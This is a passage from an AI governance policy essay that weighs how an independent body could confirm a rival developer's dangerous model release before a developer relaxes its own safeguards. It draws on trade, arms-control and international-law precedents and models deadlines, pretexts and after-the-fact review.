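If B has published dangerous weights, the body doesn't need to rush its decision on whether A may relax its own safeguards. Nobody can recall the weights, and A doesn't make anyone safer by relaxing sooner. B also can't delay the tests or alter the copies that people have already downloaded. But the people attackers might target do need to act quickly, so the body should warn them as soon as it has good evidence of the danger, even if it hasn't yet decided whether A may relax.

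The decision is different if A wants to respond by publishing weights of its own, because A couldn't undo that. Suppose a mistaken release counts as a loss of 1,000 instead of 100. Even if 90% of A's alarms are true, the body is worth having if it decides within about 75 days, whereas with a loss of 100 it wasn't worth having at all. A body could reasonably take three weeks over a request to drop an identity check and three months over a request to publish weights.

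### Deadlines, and what silence should mean

Without a deadline, B could protect itself by answering every request slowly. On the evidence so far, 45 days seems reasonable for a case about capability and refusals, and 90 days for one that depends on monitoring records. The time B spends considering a request should count toward the deadline, since B could otherwise stop the case by never replying.

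Very short deadlines would lower the quality of the work. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, after finding that the shorter interval made teams focus on running frequent evaluations rather than improving their methods.

The rules must also say what happens if the body misses its deadline. If silence counts as permission, A gains by sending a huge file at a busy time, and the body can let A relax without taking responsibility. B gains by stalling if silence counts as refusal. OpenAI's own monitoring defaults to more protection when there is doubt. When the system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

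The same default makes sense for relaxing safeguards. If the body has said nothing, A knows no more than it did when it raised the alarm. When 24% of A's alarms are true, the average loss is 76 if it relaxes at the deadline and 48 if it keeps the safeguards. Relaxing has the lower average loss only if more than a third of A's alarms are true. If A wants to publish weights, and the loss from a mistake is 1,000, that threshold rises to 83%.

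A developer whose past alarms had mostly proved correct would therefore have a fair argument for a different default. No developer has such a record yet, so for now A should keep its safeguards in place if the body has not reached a decision. The body should still have to publish which claims it has settled and what evidence it lacks, and A should be able to take the unsettled claims to a second body named in advance.

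### Interim findings and tests agreed in advance

The institutes called their joint study of K3 preliminary, so it was a kind of interim finding. It was still useful because the gap it found was large. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. If a threshold lay near the American scores, a body could reject a claim about K3 within a week. If K3 had scored 70%, the body should have said it needed more time.

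An early rejection can safely end a case, because A keeps its safeguards and can apply again with better evidence. An early confirmation is riskier, so it should permit only a change that A can reverse quickly, such as relaxing the checks for a small group of established customers. Most of A's alarms in the example are false, so early rejections would clear most cases and give the staff more time for the true alarms. They wouldn't directly reduce the losses from delay, which occur only when an alarm is true.

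Having the tests ready would save the most time. Building AISI's Zero Energy simulation took months, but GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke into it within a day. If developers had already accepted such a test, the body could run it on B's model in a few days.

But a fixed test soon stops being useful. Less than six weeks after the institutes published the American average of 76.2% on ExploitBench, OpenAI reported Astra's perfect score. A test on which the best models score 100% can't distinguish between them, and a developer could train its model on the answers, so developers should agree on a procedure for making new tests. For cybersecurity, the procedure could require 20 serious flaws that became public in the past three months, with fixed rules on tools, hints and the number of attempts. The body would prepare a new set every quarter so that one is ready when a complaint arrives.

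Getting access is likely to be the slow part of checking B's monitoring. The developers would have to agree in advance which records the body may read, who may read them and where. Otherwise, B could spend the whole 90 days negotiating those terms after A complains.

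## Would confirmation stop pretexts or give them cover?

Most of Developer A's false alarms so far have been honest mistakes. But A may want to drop its identity checks simply because they drive customers away, and use B's release as a *pretext*, a claimed trigger that isn't the real reason for the change. A can do this easily under a clause it applies by itself, because it gains from relaxing the checks, holds evidence that outsiders can't see, and doesn't need anyone's agreement.

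A could find a pretext without lying. In the 1,000-release example, A wrongly flagged 15% of the releases that had not crossed the trigger. If A examines ten such releases and acts on the first alarm, it has an 80% chance of getting a false alarm to act on. Staff who know what their managers hope for could also test B's model in six ways and pass on only the worst result. That test might be sound, and the file would look much like one from a developer that had found a real violation.

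A confirming body makes this harder, but less so if A can apply as often as it likes. The independent body in the example confirmed 5% of false alarms. If A sent it ten unfounded cases, A would have a 40% chance of getting at least one confirmed. A should therefore have to hand over all its test results, including those in B's favor, and wait some months after a failed application before applying again.

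A real violation can also serve as a pretext. B may have released a dangerous model when A was already planning to drop its checks for commercial reasons. No finding about B can reveal that plan. The only protection is to limit what A may do in response, so that its motive matters less.

### The criticism of OpenAI's clause

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported for Fortune on the reaction to OpenAI's clause. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to humanity's survival, told them that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Fortune grouped his statement with criticism of the clause, but the words it quoted are about companies racing to build AI they can't control. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, objected to the clause itself. He thought it was a sign of a coming race to the bottom, and that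 competitive pressure drives OpenAI's decisions more than safety does.

OpenAI had anticipated this criticism by making it a condition that its own safeguards stay more protective than the rival's. If every developer followed that rule, they could still race to lower their safeguards, but only to just above the level of the least careful company.

The public acknowledgment protects better against pretexts because it lets outsiders ask for the evidence. OpenAI also lets employees report suspected violations of the framework and request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. An employee may have seen a plan made months before B's release to drop the identity checks, and a confirming body that examines only B would never see that plan.

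None of this puts the decision in anyone else's hands. Governments have had the same problem for much longer, since a country that wants to escape an agreement can accuse the other side of breaking it first. They have tried several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who finds the violation | Wait before a response | How parties have avoided the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization | A panel of three | About two and a half years under the rules | Appeals to a court with no judges, and a security exception |
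| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | Inspectors report facts, and each party judges them | 35 days, plus 30 for UN sanctions | The United States left the deal |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Each side | Six months' notice to withdraw | There was no neutral check to avoid |
| Law of countermeasures | Each state, at its own risk | A demand and a notice, with an exception for urgent cases | Many disputes never reach a court |

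### Trade disputes

WTO members may not decide by themselves that another member has broken the rules. Under Article 23 of the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, they have to bring a case and then ask for authorization before they retaliate.

The two countries first have 60 days to talk, or 20 in urgent cases such as those about perishable goods. If they fail, a panel hears the case. Citizens of the countries involved can't sit on it unless both sides agree. The process from setting up the panel to adopting a ruling should take no more than nine months, or 12 with an appeal. The losing country then gets a reasonable time to comply, normally at most 15 months. If it still hasn't complied, the winner can request permission to retaliate, and the members must grant it unless all of them, including the winner, vote to refuse. If the two countries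 disagree about the amount, an arbitrator has until 60 days after the compliance period to settle it. Retaliation may only equal the harm done, and must end when the violation does.

These limits add up to about 31 months, and large cases have taken much longer. The United States complained about European subsidies to Airbus in October 2004 and got permission to retaliate in October 2019. A confirming body that followed the same timetable would be far too slow for an AI developer.

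The WTO system did, for a while, restrain countries from retaliating on their own judgment alone. Section 301 of the US Trade Act, as a WTO panel report describes it, directs the US Trade Representative to determine whether another country has denied American rights, and then to act. In 1999 the panel objected to the discretion this law reserved for the United States, but accepted the law because the US government had promised to base such decisions on WTO findings. OpenAI could similarly keep the words "rigorously confirm" and promise to rely on an outside body when applying them.

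But a party keeps such a promise only as long as it wants to. In 2018 the United States used Section 301 to put tariffs on Chinese goods without the WTO's permission. A WTO panel ruled against the tariffs in September 2020, and the United States appealed the next month to an Appellate Body that could no longer hear the case.

The WTO's Appellate Body needs three members to decide an appeal, and it has had too few since December 2019. The United States had blocked new appointments, arguing that the body exceeded its powers. A country that loses before a panel can now appeal "into the void", which prevents a final ruling and therefore any authorized retaliation. The WTO had counted 32 such appeals by April 2025, according to an encyclopedia article, *Appellate Body*. St. James reports in *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement* that the United States used one against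 a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits. In 2026 the United States again rejected a request from 130 countries to fill the seats, according to Third World Network.

Governments still use the WTO's dispute system, though. According to *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019*, they filed more complaints in 2025 than in any year since the Appellate Body's paralysis began. Some members have also agreed to send their appeals to binding arbitration, as *Appeals after the Appellate Body* explains. Governments still seem to value an independent finding even when it can't lead to retaliation.

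The WTO could have avoided the paralysis by applying its rule for appointing dispute panels to the Appellate Body. If two countries can't agree on a panel's members within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's Director-General to appoint them. Appointments to the Appellate Body require consensus, so one country can block them all. A confirming body for AI needs a rule like the one for panels, so that someone else can choose an auditor if A or B refuses to approve any.

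Another way around the WTO is its security exception, which covers action that a country "considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The United States relied on it for its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminum, including tariffs on allies. WTO panels rejected the defense in December 2022. The United States maintained that the WTO could not review its security judgments, and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case.

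OpenAI's framework has a similar gap. Even if section 4.3 required outside confirmation, OpenAI could avoid that requirement by relying on section 4.2, under which its reviewers already weigh the risk from rivals' deployments.

### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 deal lifted sanctions on Iran in exchange for limits on its nuclear program. Its text, an annex to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), set a much faster timetable for disputes than the WTO's. A commission of the participants had 15 days to resolve a complaint. Foreign ministers could then take another 15, and a three-member advisory board could give a non-binding opinion in the same period. The commission had five more days to consider that opinion. If the complaining country was still unsatisfied and itself judged the violation significant, it could stop meeting its own commitments.

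The accusing state could also notify the Security Council, which then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep UN sanctions on Iran lifted. If the resolution failed, the sanctions returned automatically. Any permanent member could veto it, so Russia and China could not protect Iran from this "snapback". The rule favored the accuser, but it restored restrictions, whereas an AI developer that won by default would remove a protection. The snapback is therefore a poor model for cases where a confirming body can't decide.

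The United States left the Iran deal without using any of these steps. In March 2018 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitored the deal, reported that Iran was implementing its commitments and that inspectors had been able to visit every site they needed to. Trump (2018) ended American participation on 8 May in *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Ceasing United States Participation*. He mentioned that Iran had twice exceeded a limit on heavy water in 2016 and had publicly refused inspectors access to military sites. But he based the decision on the national interest and criticized the deal's flaws as well as Iran's conduct. The next day the IAEA's head again confirmed that Iran was complying (UN News, *Iran deal represents ‘significant verification gain’*, 2018).

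Independent inspectors could not keep the United States in the Iran nuclear deal, but they made it hard to present the exit as a response to Iranian cheating. Iran's two heavy-water overruns were each less than one tonne above the 130-tonne limit. A body that rejected a developer's claim about a rival could likewise make it hard for the developer to use that claim as a pretext. The developer could still remove the confirmation step and relax its safeguards, but it would have to give another reason.

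The United States also lost its place in the procedure by leaving. In August 2020 it tried to trigger the snapback itself, arguing that the resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 Security Council members objected, and the Council took no action. A framework could similarly penalize a developer that relaxes without confirmation by barring it from requesting confirmation for the next year.

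France, Germany and Britain (the E3) took the opposite course. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, after the American exit, and the E3 started the dispute process on 14 January 2020. The participants extended the first 15-day period within weeks, and then indefinitely, according to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*. The E3 did not trigger the snapback until 28 August 2025, less than two months before their right to do so expired. The G7 foreign ministers confirmed that UN sanctions returned 30 days later, on the evening of 27 September, New York time. The whole process took more than five and a half years, although the written limits allowed 65 days.

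The E3 chose most of that delay because they wanted Iran to comply again and the United States to return, and they expected sanctions to make both less likely. The procedure let them formally accuse Iran without having to punish it. An AI developer could use a confirmation step in the same way, by filing a case against B and suspending the case while B repairs its filters.

The E3 foreign ministers' notification to the Security Council, *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025, adressée au Secrétaire général* (2025), separated facts from judgment. It cited IAEA reports that by May 2025 Iran held about 8,400 kg of enriched uranium, 28 times the limit, including over 400 kg enriched to 60%. The ministers themselves judged that this amounted to "significant non-performance".

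The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) rejected the notification as unlawful and contrary to the deal's dispute process. Russia's foreign ministry also disputed its legality in its *Foreign Ministry statement on the United Kingdom, Germany, and France's unlawful actions* (Iran Watch, 2025). Good inspectors did not end the argument, but they shifted much of it from what Iran had done to whether the E3 could still use the procedure. A developer that has relaxed its own safeguards without confirmation can expect the same challenge when it accuses a rival.

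Iran had also restricted the inspectors by then, and the IAEA had lost track of parts of the program. The deal required Iran to admit inspectors, so the E3 could list the lost access as a violation in itself. No AI developer is required to give its competitors such access today, so refusing it is weaker evidence against a developer.

### A missile treaty without a referee

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, had no neutral body to establish facts. Each side inspected the other's sites until 2001. Disputes went to a commission of the two governments, which could not overrule either one.

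In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. It later identified the missile as the 9M729, but kept much of its evidence secret to protect its intelligence sources. Russia said the missile's range was 480 km, just short of the banned range. Russia also accused the United States of putting launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles, which the United States denied.

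Russia displayed what it said was the missile's launch canister in January 2019. American officials stayed away because looking at a canister doesn't reveal how far the missile can fly. In February both countries suspended the treaty, and it ended on 2 August, six months after the United States gave notice. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 km.

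That test doesn't show that the accusation was a pretext, since NATO's members had backed the American finding in December 2018. But President Trump had also complained that China, which had never signed the treaty, was free to build such missiles, so the United States would have had a reason to leave even if Russia had complied. Outsiders without access to the intelligence could not tell how much each reason mattered.

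Even without a referee, five years passed between the public accusation and the end of the treaty. A referee probably wouldn't have saved it, because Russia could have withheld its flight records and the treaty let either side withdraw over "extraordinary events" that it judged a threat to its supreme interests. An inspector who could examine the missile and the Romanian launchers might at least have established which of the two complaints was sound. Without one, each government could blame the other for the treaty's end.

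If developers A and B judged each other's safeguards, A would cite confidential tests of B's model, B would cite A's weak monitoring, and each could relax its own safeguards while claiming that the other had done so first.

### Acting first, at one's own risk

When a state has no judge to turn to, international law lets it respond to another state's breach of obligations with a *countermeasure*, an act that would normally break its own obligations. The International Law Commission (2001), a group of UN legal experts, set out the conditions in its articles on state responsibility. It warned that countermeasures are open to abuse, particularly when one state is much stronger than the other.

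A state may decide for itself that another state broke the law and take countermeasures, but it does so "at its own risk". If it turns out to be wrong, it is responsible for its own breach, even if it honestly believed it was right. Before it acts, it must call on the other state to comply, notify it of the planned countermeasures and offer to negotiate. It may skip the notice for urgent measures needed to preserve its rights, such as freezing assets that the other state could move out of reach within hours.

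If the violation has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides, the state must suspend its countermeasures. It may resume them if the other state refuses to cooperate with the court. Countermeasures must also be proportionate, temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.

The commission discusses a case in which a real violation did not make the response lawful. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build dams on the Danube. Hungary abandoned its part of the work, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the shared river into a canal on its own territory. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that Hungary had broken the agreement, but that the diversion was also unlawful because it was disproportionate and deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river. By then the river had been diverted for nearly five years.

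Requiring A's response to be proportionate to B's violation helps against pretexts that cannot be detected by investigating B. If B's only fault is that its model gives novices too much help with biology, A might be allowed to drop one biology check but not its protections on model weights, and it would have to restore the check once B repaired its safeguards. A developer that wanted a large, permanent change for commercial reasons would therefore gain much less from B's violation.

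The law of countermeasures also fits poorly with a relaxation trigger. A state may direct countermeasures only at the state that broke the law, and only to make it comply. A's relaxation would barely affect B and would mostly endanger the public. The commission also rejected limiting states to responses in kind, partly because this would reward a state for outrages that its victim is unwilling to copy. In human rights, for example, a state whose citizens are mistreated may not lawfully respond by mistreating the other state's citizens. By that standard, A should put pressure on B in some other way, such as refusing to sell it cloud services.

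OpenAI could reply that its clause is not a countermeasure, because its rationale is that safeguards do less good after a rival's release, not that relaxing them would pressure the rival. That is a fair defense, but it only justifies dropping safeguards that the rival's release has made nearly useless. It doesn't justify relaxing a safeguard merely because the rival saves money by not having it.

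### Does a finding make the relaxation look approved?

Even a perfectly accurate confirming body faces a serious objection. If it can prove that B's model is dangerous and badly protected, the sensible response is to make B fix the model. Using that proof to let A become less careful would leave the public with two weakly protected models instead of one. The finding could also make A's decision look respectable, because A could point to an institute that "confirmed" the need instead of having to defend an unpopular choice with its own evidence.

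Most of the bodies that could confirm B's release, including CAISI, AISI and private auditors, have no power to make B fix its system. That explains why the confirming body wouldn't act against B itself, but not why its finding should be used mainly to allow A's relaxation. Others could use the finding to act against B, just as the IAEA's reports on Iran were valuable because others could act on them, even though the IAEA couldn't impose sanctions.

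Seeking a fix to B's safeguards before letting A relax its own could answer more of the objection. A WTO case usually aims first to end the violation, with retaliation as the last resort. A confirming body could likewise send its finding first to B and any regulator with power over B. A could relax its safeguards only if B had not repaired its own within a fixed time and no regulator had stepped in. If the European Commission restricted B's model in the EU, for instance, A would have no case for weaker safeguards there.

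This works less well once B has published its model's weights, because no regulator can recall them. In that case the right response may be both to act against B and to let A drop a safeguard that no longer protects anyone, though the objection treats these as alternatives.

The body could also limit its finding to facts, as the IAEA did. It would report that B's model crosses A's threshold and how long an attacker needs to get past each company's safeguards, but not whether A should relax its safeguards. A would then have to announce that decision as its own, as the E3 did when they judged Iran's violations significant.

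News coverage might leave out the careful wording, though. A headline like "Institute confirms rival's model is unsafe" is likely to help A whatever the institute writes about its neutrality. A body that reports only facts about B also can't stop A from using a true violation as a pretext, but judging A's response would make the body partly responsible for it.

Whether confirmation leads to more relaxations depends on how much A fears criticism when it acts alone. In the 1,000-release example, A raised about 188 alarms and the independent body confirmed about 45. Suppose A would act on every confirmed alarm, but would act on only some of its alarms if there were no independent body. Confirmation then increases the total number of relaxations if A would otherwise have acted on fewer than 24% of its alarms, but increases the number of *mistaken* relaxations only if A would have acted on fewer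 than 5%.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have used its clause since publishing it in April 2025. If embarrassment has held it back, a confirming body could well cause relaxations that would otherwise never happen. If OpenAI hasn't yet had a strong enough reason, growing competition may give it one, and the body would then prevent more relaxations than it caused. The evidence so far fits both explanations.

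### Review after the event

A different kind of check, suggested by the law of countermeasures, would let A relax first and explain itself afterwards, with a penalty if its claim about B turned out to be unfounded. On the day it relaxed, A would have to give a reviewer its evidence, including every test it had run on B's model and the internal documents that proposed the change. The reviewer could see what A knew at the time and whether it had planned the change before B's release.

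Such a review gives no advance approval, so A can't use it as cover when it makes the change. It also doesn't delay A when A is right. The reviewer can examine what happened to A's safeguards instead of predicting it. The reviewer is also better placed than a confirming body to examine A's motive, because the review covers A's decision as well as B's conduct.

The larger the penalty, the more confident A would have to be in its claim before relaxing. Suppose relaxing is worth 10 to A, and the reviewer condemns 80% of false claims but also 10% of true ones. With a penalty of 25, relaxing is worthwhile only if A believes its claim is at least 57% likely to be true. A penalty of 50 raises this to 86%. Above 100, A would never relax, even if it were certain that B had crossed the trigger, because the risk of a mistaken verdict would outweigh the gain.

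Fining a developer for a mistake it made despite taking care would be harsh, and fear of a fine might stop A from acting on real violations. A could instead have to restore its safeguards after any mistake, but pay a fine only if it had hidden evidence or made a claim that no reasonable developer would have believed. This would be fairer but would deter pretexts less, because the reviewer would have to prove the misconduct. If it could do so in only 20% of the cases where misconduct occurred, the fine would have to be more than five times A's gain to deter a deliberate pretext.

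California already punishes some false claims of this kind. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has barred large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their own safety frameworks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If OpenAI announced that it had rigorously confirmed a trigger when it had not, the state's attorney general might have a case. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than a frontier developer could gain by dropping an expensive safeguard.

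The main weakness of a later review is that the public bears the risk in the meantime. If A acted on all its alarms in the 1,000-release example, and a reviewer reversed each of the 143 mistakes after 90 days, A's safeguards would still be wrongly weakened for a total of about 35 years. If the independent body had to confirm each alarm first, A would make seven mistakes, which would total seven years even if each lasted a full year. A large penalty would narrow the gap by making A more selective, but it would not undo a change that A can't reverse or make up for a catastrophe.

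A reviewer may also hesitate to reverse a change that customers are used to. The Danube stayed in its new channel after the Court ruled, partly because the Court accepted that it could not ignore what both countries had already built. A developer that expects such leniency has a reason to act first and make the change hard to undo.

Prior confirmation is therefore the better check on permanent or dangerous changes, and later review suits small ones that A can undo within days. The two can also be combined. A confirming body could report the facts about B before A relaxes, and a different reviewer, with no earlier approval of its own to defend, could judge afterwards whether A had gone further than those facts justified.

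A narrow exception for urgent measures may also be justified. Suppose criminals are using B's model to break into hospitals, and A's safeguards prevent the hospitals' security staff from getting help with their defenses. A could reasonably lift those restrictions for verified defenders the same day. It would have to notify the confirming body at once, keep the restrictions for everyone else, and restore them for the defenders after 30 days unless the body had confirmed the threat. Losing customers to B would not count as urgent, because A can survive a few weeks of lost business.
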